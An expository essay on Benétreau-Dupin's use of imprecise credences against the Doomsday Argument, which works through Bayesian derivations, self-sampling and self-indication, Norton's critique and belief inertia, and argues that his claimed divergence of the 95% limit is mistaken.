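# Benétreau-Dupin's imprecise-probability objection to the Doomsday Argument, and its bearing on Sleeping Beauty

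## What does the Doomsday Argument claim, and what is an imprecise credence?

The Doomsday Argument infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. In two 2015 papers, the philosopher Yann Benétreau-Dupin objected that this inference treats ignorance as information, because someone with no idea how many humans there will ever be should not be able to work out a limit on that number from their place in the birth order alone. In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (preprint dated 2018), he proposes representing the ignorance by a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and argues that the prediction then disappears. The companion paper, *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, takes up the philosopher of science John Norton's complaint that Bayesian reasoning cannot distinguish evidence that is neutral about a claim from evidence against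 it.

### Credences and Bayes's theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A person's prior is the credence they hold before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the credence they hold afterwards. Bayesians, who treat credences as probabilities, get from prior to posterior with Bayes's theorem:

p(H|E) = p(E|H) × p(H) / p(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". The likelihood, p(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. With two rival hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The new odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the evidence is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival, odds of 1 to 4 for that hypothesis become 10 to 4.

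The hypotheses in the Doomsday Argument concern the total population, N, the number of humans who will ever be born. The evidence is a person's birth rank, r, their position in the order of all human births. Nobody knows their rank exactly. In *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, but warns that no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past. Philosophers writing on the argument have mostly used an older figure of 60 billion.

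### The Carter–Leslie version

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter discovered the argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published the first clear statement of it in 1989. Bostrom and the cosmologist Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), both work with two possible totals, 200 billion humans and 200 trillion.

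Your rank is possible on both totals but more probable on the smaller. If you were equally likely to be any of the N humans, the probability of having your particular rank is 1/N, which is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so taking your rank into account multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000.

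Suppose you began with a 5% credence in the smaller total, based on what you know about nuclear war, asteroids and other threats. Your odds of 1 to 19 become 1,000 to 19, and your credence rises to about 98%. If you had begun at one in a thousand, you would end near 50%, and if you had begun at one in a million, you would end at about one in a thousand. Your exact rank makes no difference here, because any rank below 200 billion gives the same factor.

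Leslie stressed that the argument raises the probability of early extinction but does not forecast it. Someone who was extremely confident of a long future may remain fairly confident of it, and anything that lowers the ordinary risks of extinction also lowers the posterior probability. Bostrom adds that the result follows from the priors and likelihoods by arithmetic, so the premise that needs defending is the likelihood of 1/N.

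### Gott's version

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version of the argument, which began with durations. If nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Taking our species to be 200,000 years old, Gott estimated that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

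Benétreau-Dupin attacks a variant that counts births instead of years. It runs as follows:

1. Nothing is special about your rank, so p(r|N) = 1/N for every total N that is at least r.
2. Nothing is known about N, so the prior is p(N) = k/N, where k is a constant.
3. The overall probability of the rank comes from adding up over all totals that allow it. This is the integral of (1/N) × (k/N) from r to infinity, which equals k/r.
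4. By Bayes's theorem the posterior is p(N|r) = (k/N²) / (k/r) = r/N².

The credence that N is no greater than some number x is then 1 − r/x, which equals 0.95 when x is 20r. If your rank is about 100 billion, you should therefore be 95% confident that no more than 2 trillion humans will ever be born. PRB projects roughly 135 million births a year between 2022 and 2035, and at that pace the remaining 1.9 trillion births would take about 14,000 years. The same formula gives even odds that N is at most 2r, which would mean that at least half of all humans have already been born.

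The prior k/N is improper, meaning that its weights don't add up to 1 as an ordinary prior's do. It gives the same weight to every tenfold range, so totals between 10 and 100 billion get as much weight as totals between 100 billion and a trillion, and so on upwards. There is no largest range, so the weights add up to infinity however small k is. Many statisticians still use this prior for a quantity whose scale is unknown, and they defend the practice when the posterior does add up to 1, as r/N² does. The value of k doesn't matter because it cancels in the last step. Benétreau-Dupin describes the choice of prior as fairly standard but contentious.

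Leslie's reasoner starts with estimates of the dangers and revises them upward. Gott's reasoner has no such estimates, which Bostrom considers a crucial flaw. A member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age. We also know a good deal that bears on human survival, so Bostrom concludes that Gott's version fails for our species. Benétreau-Dupin instead accepts the assumption of ignorance and asks how it could yield a numerical prediction.

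### Self-sampling, self-indication and Neal's alternative

The likelihood 1/N rests on a premise that Bostrom named the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers among whom you count yourself. His *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* describes a hundred people in a hundred cubicles. Ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside, ten are red, and nobody can see the colour of their own. If everyone follows SSA and bets on blue, ninety people win, compared with about fifty if everyone tosses a coin instead.

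That reasoning is persuasive for cubicles, but it is hard to say who belongs to the reference class when no experimenter has assembled it. Olum imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, you should be about 99% sure of heads, because on tails you would probably have been a chimpanzee. Otherwise, you should stay at 50%. Your credence in heads would then depend on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to count as observers, even though you know you are not a chimpanzee.

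The most common reply to the argument, according to the astronomer Brian Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to how many there are. This brings in a factor of N before you consider your rank, and the Carter–Leslie shift cancels in one line:

p(N|r) ∝ (1/N) × N × p(N) = p(N)

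The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The odds on the smaller total first fall by a factor of 1,000 and then rise by the same factor, so they end up where ordinary evidence had put them. Gott's limit also disappears, because the posterior is his prior k/N again, with totals below r ruled out. Its weights still add up to infinity, so no finite number has 95% of the credence below it.

Whether to accept SIA depends on whether coming into existence is more like being drawn at random or being guaranteed a place. Olum compares two experiments in which a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. In the first, the experimenter draws the subjects at random from a huge pool. Finding yourself in a room is then evidence for the thousand, and reading a number between 1 and 10 on the door brings you back to even odds. In the second, the experimenter has guaranteed you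 a place however the coin falls. Being in a room is then no evidence either way, so a number between 1 and 10 makes you 99% sure that there are only ten people. Olum thinks that coming into existence resembles the random draw, because nobody's place in the world was guaranteed.

SIA faces an objection known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the data equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other implies ten. A believer in SIA favours the first theory by a trillion to one, and hardly any experiment could change their mind. Bostrom rejects SIA for this reason. Lacki finds the same fault in the Doomsday Argument, which favours smaller populations but also yields near certainty about distant matters that nobody has observed.

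The statistician Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) gives up both assumptions. Under full non-indexical conditioning, you take into account everything you know, including all your memories, except the "indexical" fact that the memories are yours. Your evidence is only that someone with exactly these memories exists. The method needs no reference class, and its results usually agree with those of SSA and SIA together. Trillions of later births would not change the probability that someone with your early twenty-first-century memories exists, so under this method the Doomsday Argument does not change your prior. Neal dismisses Gott's version of the argument because he finds no support for its assumption that we occupy a typical position. Benétreau-Dupin is not sure that this refutes Gott's version, and challenges the prior rather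 than the likelihood.

### Imprecise credences

A single number can represent ignorance poorly. Aron Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of a hundred marbles whose colours you know nothing about. Under the principle of indifference, you give equal credence to possibilities that you have no reason to tell apart. Your credence that a marble drawn at random will be black is then 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the colours named by the eleven basic colour terms of English, even though your evidence is the same in both cases.

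Even when a single number seems the natural credence, it may not reflect how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that you have never seen tossed. A Bayesian with one probability function will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 in both cases, although the evidence supports that number only for the fair coin.

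An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions, called the credal set. The philosopher James M. Joyce defended this model in 2010, in a tradition that goes back to Isaac Levi in the 1970s, and Benétreau-Dupin adopts Joyce's version. The credal set is like a committee in which each member holds one complete and precise set of credences. The committee decides by unanimous vote, as Jennifer Rose Carr puts it in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2019). The agent believes what all the members agree on and has no settled opinion where they differ.

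The committee's members can agree on things that the ranges of their credences don't show. Suppose an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty others, each blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The members' credences in drawing blue range from 0 to 2/3, and so do their credences in drawing yellow. Yet each member's two credences add up to exactly 2/3, so the agent has a precise credence of 2/3 in drawing blue or yellow.

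When evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes's theorem, and the new credal set is the collection of the results, not their average. Suppose a factory makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads one time in four. You have one of its coins but don't know which kind, and your committee's credences that it is heads-heavy run from 0.2 to 0.8. The coin lands heads. That result is three times as likely with a heads-heavy coin, so every member's odds triple, and the range becomes roughly 0.43 to 0.92. Some members remain below one half, so you still have no view on whether the coin is more likely heads-heavy than not. A second head triples the odds again, which moves the range to about 0.69 to 0.97, and all the members now agree that the coin is more likely heads-heavy.

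The method applies to N as well as to coins. A credal set can contain members whose credences fall at different rates as N grows, and Benétreau-Dupin replaces Gott's prior with a set of this kind.

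## How is the prediction supposed to disappear, and does the mathematics work?

Benétreau-Dupin argues that we should not learn anything from neutral assumptions alone. He objects that Gott's version of the argument derives a number from two supposedly neutral assumptions: indifference about N, expressed by the prior k/N, and typicality, the assumption that nothing is special about your rank. He finds the same pattern in cosmology. The physicist Steven Weinberg and his collaborators predicted the energy density of empty space by giving equal prior weight to every value that allows life and treating us as typical observers. Their prediction came within a few orders of magnitude of the observed value, whereas the estimate from particle physics was off by 120 orders of magnitude.

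The 20 in Gott's limit comes from typicality, which gives you a 95% credence, before you know your rank r, that you are not among the first 5% of humans, and so that N is less than 20r. Gott's limit is this statement with your actual rank filled in. The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains for durations why filling in the actual value needs a justification. If you know that something is in progress but not how old it is, Gott's rule holds whatever your prior. Once you learn its age, whether the rule holds depends on your prior. For example, someone who already knew the total duration could work out exactly how much time was left and would not need Gott's rule.

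Given the likelihood 1/N, k/N is the only prior under which learning your rank never changes your view of how far through human history you are. This prior also gives every tenfold range of N the same weight, which is a definite opinion about N. So the prediction comes from your rank and from a prior that is less neutral than it looks.

### The replies he sets aside

Benétreau-Dupin rejects SIA as a general principle. He quotes the philosopher Dennis Dieks, who objected that under such a principle "armchair philosophizing would suffice for deciding between cosmological models" and that an infinite universe would be certain before anyone made any observations.

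This is the Presumptuous Philosopher again, and Neal has a partial answer. He thinks the objection is weak when two theories agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how densely observers populate it. His example is Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, perhaps 1% to 10% of it. If the zone is 1%, SIA cuts the odds on this theory by a factor of 100 against a rival on which planets form everywhere. If astronomers then find that the sun lies in the zone, the odds return to where they started, because that finding is 100 times as probable on Marochnik's theory as on the rival. This seems reasonable, because the two theories agree about how common observers are inside the zone.

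Neal thinks that the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion when theories disagree about the size of the universe. A short and a long human future differ in how many people the same universe contains, so they look more like Marochnik's case than Dieks's infinite universe.

*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, by the physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), also argued that the greater chance of existing in a larger population cancels the shift towards smaller totals. Leslie had already considered this reply and was not convinced, because he thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been immaterial souls hoping for a body, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were.

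If SIA is acceptable, it removes Gott's limit without imprecise credences, because the posterior is then proportional to 1/N, like Gott's improper prior. Kopf and colleagues think a vague prior like Gott's, if used at all, should be applied before you take your own existence into account.

Benétreau-Dupin doubts that Neal's full non-indexical conditioning applies to Gott's version of the Doomsday Argument. Neal worked through only Leslie's version, but his calculation also applies to Gott's. The method rules out values of N below r and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With the prior k/N, those probabilities cannot be rescaled to sum to 1, as is also the case under SIA, so Gott's limit does not follow. However, the reasoner has no usable credences about N without a proper prior.

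Benétreau-Dupin also argues that giving up typicality would not remove the prediction. Suppose that, instead of treating every rank as equally likely, you expected to be about a tenth of the way through human history. You would then predict a total near 10r. If you expected to be nine tenths of the way through, you would predict about 1.1r. He finds that a prediction remains even as the expected position moves towards the very beginning.

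That is only partly right. If you assume that you are somewhere in the first 1% of births, with every place in that 1% equally likely, the 95% limit under Gott's prior is 2,000r. If you assume that you are in the first millionth, the limit is 20 million r. Each assumption yields a limit, but the limits grow without bound as the assumed fraction approaches zero.

Expecting to be early also differs from having no expectation about your rank. Kopf and colleagues consider the assumption that your rank and the total population are independent, except that your rank cannot exceed the total. Learning your rank then only rules out smaller totals, and the prior k/N again gives no upper limit on the total. Whether a prediction survives without typicality depends on which assumption replaces typicality.

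### The proposed credal set

Benétreau-Dupin leaves the likelihood at 1/N and changes the prior. He agrees with Norton that no single probability function represents ignorance well, and he proposes a credal set made up of these functions:

c_γ(N) = k_γ / N^γ, with γ > 1

The exponent γ determines how fast a member's credence falls as N grows. When N doubles, the credence falls to a quarter if γ is 2, and to slightly less than half if γ is just above 1. Benétreau-Dupin excludes γ = 1 because it would give Gott's improper prior. The constant k_γ makes the weights add up to 1.

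Each member, once updated on r, gives its own 95% limit for N. The agent believes only what holds for every member, so the agent's limit must be at least as high as each of theirs. Benétreau-Dupin claims that the members' limits grow without bound as γ approaches 1. If so, no finite limit would hold for every member, and the agent could no longer predict one for N.

Benétreau-Dupin defines the functions on all positive real numbers, but the area under 1/N^γ between 0 and 1 is infinite when γ is greater than 1, so no constant can make the total area 1. Starting the functions at N = 1 solves this and gives k_γ = γ − 1. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* avoids the problem by defining them on the positive whole numbers. The cutoff doesn't affect the posterior, because your rank r rules out every N below r.

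### Checking the limit

The claim about divergence is easy to check:

1. The prior times the likelihood is proportional to 1/N^(γ+1), for every N that is at least r.
2. The integral of 1/N^(γ+1) from r to infinity is 1/(γ r^γ). Dividing by it gives the posterior, c_γ(N|r) = γ r^γ / N^(γ+1).
3. The credence that N exceeds some number x is the integral of this posterior from x to infinity, which is (r/x)^γ.
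4. Setting (r/x)^γ equal to 0.05 and solving for x gives the 95% limit, x = r × 20^(1/γ).

The 95% upper limit on N is about 4.5r when γ is 2, 15.2r when γ is 1.1 and 19.4r when γ is 1.01. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 20r, Gott's figure, rather than diverging. Every member of the set assigns a probability of more than 95% to N being no greater than 20r, so the agent is more than 95% confident of this too.

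The calculation is standard. Kopf and colleagues had already shown in 1994 that a prior proportional to 1/N^s leads to a posterior proportional to 1/N^(s+1).

Two quantities do diverge as γ approaches 1, and either might explain the mistake. One is the average of N under the posterior, γr/(γ − 1), which is 2r when γ is 2, 11r when γ is 1.1 and 101r when γ is 1.01. But a distribution with an infinite average can still have a finite 95% limit, as Gott's posterior r/N² does. The other is the 95% limit you get if you rule out totals below r but leave out the likelihood 1/N. It equals r × 20^(1/(γ−1)), which is 20r when γ is 2 and about 10 trillion times r when γ is 1.1. This second limit therefore diverges for someone who starts from these priors and accepts SIA or Neal's method, but Benétreau-Dupin relies on neither.

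No correction seems to have appeared. Benétreau-Dupin's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015), repeats the claim, as does *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*. The journal's page for his article carries no correction notice, and the PhilSci archive's record of the manuscript he deposited in July 2014 shows no later change. In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Robert Northcott lists the article among recent contributions but takes no position on it and does not check its mathematics.

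### A credal set that does remove the prediction

A different choice of priors repairs the argument. Benétreau-Dupin writes that he has no reason to exclude any prior that decreases steadily and tends to zero as N grows. This condition admits many priors besides his power laws, such as one that is almost flat up to some huge total M and then drops quickly towards zero.

With a prior like that, the posterior is roughly proportional to 1/N between r and M. The credence that N is no greater than x is then about ln(x/r) / ln(M/r), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the 95% limit is

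x ≈ r × (M/r)^0.95

If M is 10,000r, the limit is about 6,310r. If M is 1,000,000r, it is about 501,000r. The set contains such a prior for every M, so the limits have no upper bound and the members share no prediction. Lowering the confidence level doesn't produce a shared prediction, because the exponent changes from 0.95 to 0.5 or 0.01 and the limit still grows with M. The only bound common to all the members is that N is at least r.

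Benétreau-Dupin's conclusion depends on adding further distributions that meet his criteria, because Gott's limit still holds with the power laws alone. Yet he says that adding further distributions would not change his conclusion.

The same is true of any prior that falls at least as fast as 1/N for totals above r. To see why, write g for N times the prior. If the prior falls at least as fast as 1/N, then g never rises as N grows. The posterior is proportional to g/N². Let G be the value of g at N = 20r:

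- Above 20r, g is at most G, so the weight there is at most G/(20r).
- Between r and 20r, g is at least G, so the weight there is at least 19G/(20r).

The totals above 20r therefore get at most one twentieth of the posterior credence, so the 95% limit is no higher than 20r. To remove the prediction, a set must include priors that fall more slowly than 1/N over longer and longer stretches. Every proper prior must start falling faster somewhere, as the nearly flat priors do at M, because even weights of 1/N add up to infinity.

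Benétreau-Dupin requires that, for every N, the set contain functions whose slope at N is as close to zero as you like. This requirement looks designed to bring in slowly falling priors, but the power laws already satisfy it. As γ approaches 1, the constant γ − 1 approaches zero, so the whole curve sinks towards the axis and flattens out. Bayes's theorem then scales the curve back up, so the posterior depends on how fast the prior falls relative to its height, not on the height itself.

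A defender of Gott could argue that someone ignorant of N should not admit the slow priors, because a prior that is flat up to M puts 90% of its weight between M/10 and M, and nobody without information about N would believe that. But the set represents ignorance through the disagreement among its members, so no single member has to represent it.

Excluding the slow priors also builds in an opinion about N. Every power law with γ above 1 gives each tenfold range less weight than the one below it. If the set contains only these priors, then before we learn r, all of them make N more likely to lie between 1 and 10 trillion than between 10 and 100 trillion. By Benétreau-Dupin's own standard, someone with no information about N should not believe this, so the wider set suits his purpose better than the one he wrote down.

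The wider set, however, is awkward for Benétreau-Dupin, because he rejects SIA but needs members who reach the same conclusions about N as people who accept it. A member whose prior is flat up to M ends with the same posterior as a believer in SIA who started from Gott's prior, k/N, cut off at M, because SIA turns k/N into a flat prior.

### Having a prediction and shifting towards smaller totals

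In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin argues that any single prior leads to a prediction for N at any confidence level, so only an infinite set of priors can avoid one. The first claim is true for proper priors, but for a reason unrelated to birth rank. The weights of a proper prior add up to 1, so adding them from the smallest N upward reaches 0.95 at some finite N. Anyone with a single proper prior therefore has a 95% upper limit for N before they learn their birth rank, r. An improper prior can avoid a limit, as a flat one does, but only by giving a posterior that doesn't add up to 1.

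What makes the Doomsday Argument controversial is that the likelihood 1/N moves credence towards smaller totals. The size of this effect varies a great deal from prior to prior:

| Prior | 95% limit if r only rules out smaller totals | 95% limit with the likelihood 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| k/N² | 20r | 4.5r |
| k/N^1.5 | 400r | 7.4r |
| k/N^1.1 | about 10 trillion r | 15.2r |
| k/N (Gott's) | none | 20r |
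| nearly flat up to 10,000r | 9,500r | 6,310r |
| nearly flat up to 1,000,000r | 950,000r | 501,000r |

With the k/N² prior, the 95% limit was already fairly low, and the likelihood lowers it by a factor of between four and five. With k/N^1.1, the low limit comes almost entirely from the likelihood. The nearly flat priors keep most of their high limits, but they shift more than the change in the 95% limit suggests. For the one that extends to 10,000r, the median of N falls from about 5,000r to 100r. The priors in the wider credal set therefore agree on no upper limit, but all of them still shift towards an earlier end.

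## Does the objection stop the Carter–Leslie shift without making learning impossible?

An imprecise prior blocks the Carter–Leslie shift only if the credal set is extremely wide. With the earlier totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, your birth rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000. If your credal set for the smaller total runs from 0.01 to 0.5, learning your rank moves the range to about 0.91 to 0.999. You become highly confident of the smaller total even though you started with no settled estimate of the danger.

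A member of the set ends below one half only if it starts below 1 in 1,001, and it ends at 0.01 only if it starts at about 1 in 99,000. A set that includes every value strictly between 0 and 1 has a starting value for every end value, so its range doesn't change. But every member's credence in the smaller total still rises. Vallinder counts evidence as determinately favouring a hypothesis when this happens, and by that standard your rank still favours the smaller total, although you can't conclude from the maximal range how likely that total is.

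Benétreau-Dupin offers his credal set as an answer to Gott's version of the argument, and leaves Leslie's shift to other methods such as Neal's. A credal set with a maximal range would also suit Leslie's reasoner badly, because that reasoner starts with estimates of the dangers. But Benétreau-Dupin takes up Norton's complaint about ignorance, and Norton directed that complaint at the shift itself.

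### Neutral and unfavourable evidence

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, compares two theories on which Planck's constant, h, differs from universe to universe. On the first, we have no indication of what values h takes, so we have no evidence either way about whether it lies in a given small interval. On the second, universes form by a random process whose law spreads the probability of h broadly, so we have good evidence that h lies outside any given small interval. A single probability function gives the small interval a low probability in both cases. It therefore also gives a high probability in both cases to h lying outside the interval, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

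Norton thinks that a representation of complete ignorance should survive two changes:

- **Redescription.** If you know nothing about h, you know nothing about its square root. Ignorance about h gives equal support to the intervals 0–1 and 1–2. Ignorance about the square root gives equal support to h lying in 0–1 and in 1–4. The intervals 1–2 and 1–4 then have the same support, although one contains the other.
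- **Negation.** If you have no idea whether a claim is true, you have no idea whether it is false, so the claim and its negation should have the same support.

No probability function behaves like this. Norton therefore gives every claim that the evidence leaves open the same value, I, for "ignorance" or "indifference". "A" and "A or B" both get I, so support, unlike probability, is not additive.

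Norton then applies this to the Doomsday Argument, where T is the total duration of a process that has lasted t years so far. The likelihood 1/T was meant to express only that no moment in the process is special. The same constant for every T would express that too, but probabilities must add up to 1, so the constant has to shrink as T grows. Norton instead starts by assigning the same value, I, to any two end times later than t. Both imply that the process has lasted at least t years, so learning this gives no reason to favour either, and both stay at I. Norton removes the shift because he gives up the likelihood 1/T, which Benétreau-Dupin keeps.

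Norton's result depends on taking the evidence to be only that the end has not yet come. Your exact position is stronger evidence if you could equally well have occupied any other. Norton replies that we do not know which clock makes our position random. It might count years, births or volumes of expanding space. If all clocks are treated equally, every finite stretch of the future gets the same support. But someone who accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption thinks we should count observers, so the dispute is again about whether to accept that assumption.

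Norton also argues that the choice of units should make no difference, and mistakenly concludes that the posterior must be proportional to 1/T, which cannot add up to 1. Gott's posterior, t/T², also gives the same answer in days as in years, with a 95% limit of 20 times the present age in either unit.

### Can a set of functions represent ignorance?

Norton rejects sets of probability functions as a remedy. He thinks they only simulate ignorance, because a set represents someone as holding all the possible beliefs at once, while an ignorant person holds none of them. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* replies that the agent has a single state of belief, made up only of what all the functions in the set have in common.

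Benétreau-Dupin's example is a committee of three with credences about which of three balls will come out of an urn:

| Member | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The committee favours no ball over the others. A single function that gave each ball 1/3 would also favour none, but it would make the odds two to one against each. The committee has no view on whether ball 1 is more likely to come out than not, since A thinks it is and B and C think it isn't.

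Additivity is harder to avoid. All three members give "ball 1 or ball 2" a higher credence than "ball 1": A has 0.95 against 0.9, B has 0.95 against 0.05, and C has 0.1 against 0.05. The agent is therefore more confident of "ball 1 or ball 2", whereas Norton would give both claims the same value, I.

Norton also asks for self-duality, which means that belief and disbelief should have the same structure. For a credal set, this would require each member to have a partner whose credence in every claim equals the member's credence in its negation. A's partner would have credences of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95 in the three balls. These add up to 2, so the partner is not a probability function. Benétreau-Dupin settles for a weaker condition, under which a member may have a different partner for each claim. (His three-member committee narrowly fails even this, as he acknowledges: A's 0.9 for ball 1 calls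 for a member with 0.1, and the others have 0.05.)

Benétreau-Dupin gives up self-duality because he sees no compelling reason for it and because he wants a state of ignorance that evidence can change. Suppose the committee's figures are averages over possible biases of the urn, and each member gives its own figures the weight of one earlier draw. If ball 1 then comes out in 50 of 100 draws, the members' credences in it lie between about 0.496 and 0.504. It is unclear how the same draws would change Norton's I.

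Norton has since accepted a general form of this difficulty. He had long hoped to find a calculus with a neutral starting point but concluded, as he explains in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that no calculus of induction can start out fully neutral and still allow substantial learning. His proof relies on the freedom to subdivide possibilities. For example, "She is in Boston" can be divided into as many separate locations in Boston as you care to distinguish. A logic with no outside information must treat the finest possibilities alike, so further subdivision keeps changing the degrees of support unless the logic gives every claim the same support.

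Norton thanks Benétreau-Dupin, among others, for urging him to write this account. Few works seem to reply directly to Benétreau-Dupin. PhilArchive lists 13 works that cite *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, including Norton's book and the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of imprecise probabilities. The most relevant criticism comes from general work on imprecise credences.

### Belief inertia

The set of all probability functions meets Norton's criteria, according to Benétreau-Dupin, but it rules out learning. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Drawing a green marble is ten times as probable in the first case. Drawing three in a row, with each one put back before the next draw, therefore multiplies the odds that all the marbles are green by 1,000, as your birth rank does for the odds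 in the Doomsday Argument. But if your credence that all the marbles are green covers everything between 0 and 1, drawing green marbles leaves it unchanged, however many you draw.

This is belief inertia, and it makes the maximal range a poor answer to the Doomsday Argument. Nobody who had seen four billion green marbles should remain undecided about the urn. Joyce accepts the result for a coin of unknown bias, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no settled view of what the tosses would show. Vallinder replies that the problem extends far beyond coins. If your initial set must include every function compatible with having no evidence, you remain maximally undecided about any claim that your evidence does not logically prove or refute.

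Statisticians who use imprecise probabilities usually prefer near-ignorance, a wide credal set that leaves out dogmatic priors, which hardly respond to evidence. Benétreau-Dupin shares this preference, as did the statistician Peter Walley. Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regarded maximally wide priors as trivial models but thought that priors close to them could lead to reasonable posteriors.

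Vallinder proves for the coin that excluding extreme credences is not enough to make learning possible. Suppose the set includes only credence functions that assign heads on the first toss a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them may have a prior equivalent to five million earlier tosses, four million of them heads. After a thousand real tosses, half of them heads, its credence in heads is still about 0.8. The set contains a member equally resistant to evidence for every value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the range never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

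Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of heads to tails in these imaginary tosses, but that again limits only the credence in heads on the first toss. The limit has to apply to the number of imaginary tosses. If no member is based on more than 100 imaginary tosses, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55 after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses.

### Near-ignorance about the total population

With only two possible totals, near-ignorance can stop the shift and still allow learning. Rinard offers the interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999 as one accurate way to describe a sensible attitude towards a marble of unknown colour, though she leaves open which values inside it belong. If your credences in the smaller total fill that interval, multiplying the odds by 1,000 raises the lowest credence to only 0.01, and you still have no view. Drawing three green marbles from Rinard's urn would have the same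 effect, but drawing six would raise the lowest credence to 0.91.

This protection depends on the totals being compared and on the lowest initial credence. If the larger total is 200 quadrillion instead of 200 trillion, your rank multiplies the odds by a million and the lowest credence rises to 0.91. If the set starts at 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the original factor of 1,000 raises every credence in it above one half. Ignorance about human survival does not determine which lowest credence to choose.

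The same choice arises when N can take any value. The wider credal set removes Gott's limit only because M, the value of N up to which a prior is nearly flat, has no upper bound. Capping M restores an upper limit on N.

Without a cap, some members of the set assign a low credence to small N despite almost any evidence for it. For example, astronomers might report an approaching comet, and their report might be a million times as probable if N is at most 2r as it is if N is larger. Before the report, but after taking your rank into account, a member with a nearly flat prior assigns a credence of about ln 2 / ln(M/r) to N being at most 2r. This credence falls towards zero as M grows. If M/r has more than about 30 million digits, the credence is still below 1% after the report. The set contains such members however strong the report is, unless the report rules out the larger totals altogether.

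Benétreau-Dupin proposes to exclude dogmatic priors by requiring a minimum variance, a measure of how spread out a prior is. This removes priors that put nearly all their weight on very small totals. The nearly flat priors remain, because their variance is enormous. Excluding them requires a maximum variance, which amounts to a cap on M.

The cap on M can be high enough to avoid any warning of doom. If M is at most 10²⁰ × r, the members share a 95% limit of about 10¹⁹ × r, or 10³⁰ people if your rank is 100 billion. The credences in the set also respond easily to evidence. The most resistant member starts with a credence of about 1.5% that N is at most 2r, and a report 1,000 times as probable if that hypothesis is true as if it is false raises this to 94%.

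But the limit now comes from the cap, which the evidence does not supply. This is the dilemma Vallinder raises for Joyce. The restrictions that make learning possible go beyond the evidence, and the complaint against precise priors was that they do the same. The dilemma applies equally to Benétreau-Dupin, who objects to Gott's prior on similar grounds. The best answer, which Vallinder himself suggests, is that any usable prior goes beyond the evidence, but a wide set of functions need not go as far beyond it as a single function does. This defends imprecise credences, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that ignorance alone yields no limit.

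Changing the rule for updating does not help. One proposal is to discard any member of the credal set that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. A member whose prior is nearly flat up to M gives your rank r a probability of about ln(M/r)/M, which tends to zero as M grows. Any threshold would therefore remove all members with M above some point and bring back the upper limit. Vallinder adds that the order in which you receive evidence could then affect your final beliefs, and that the rule might discard every member.

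Evidence about birth rank is itself imprecise, which creates a further difficulty. *A dilemma for the imprecise bayesian* (Kim 2016) examines two rules for handling imprecise evidence. One sometimes changes the agent's credences when no new evidence has arrived, and the other can produce very precise credences without enough evidence to justify them. This problem affects Gott's limit, which depends on your exact rank, but not the two-total shift, which doesn't.

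### Interval dominance and the cosmological constant

Benétreau-Dupin also applies imprecise credences to Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Weinberg gave each possible density equal prior weight, then weighted each by the average number of galaxies that would form, as a stand-in for the number of observers. Benétreau-Dupin replaces the equal weights with a set of priors that favour different densities, so that the set as a whole favours none.

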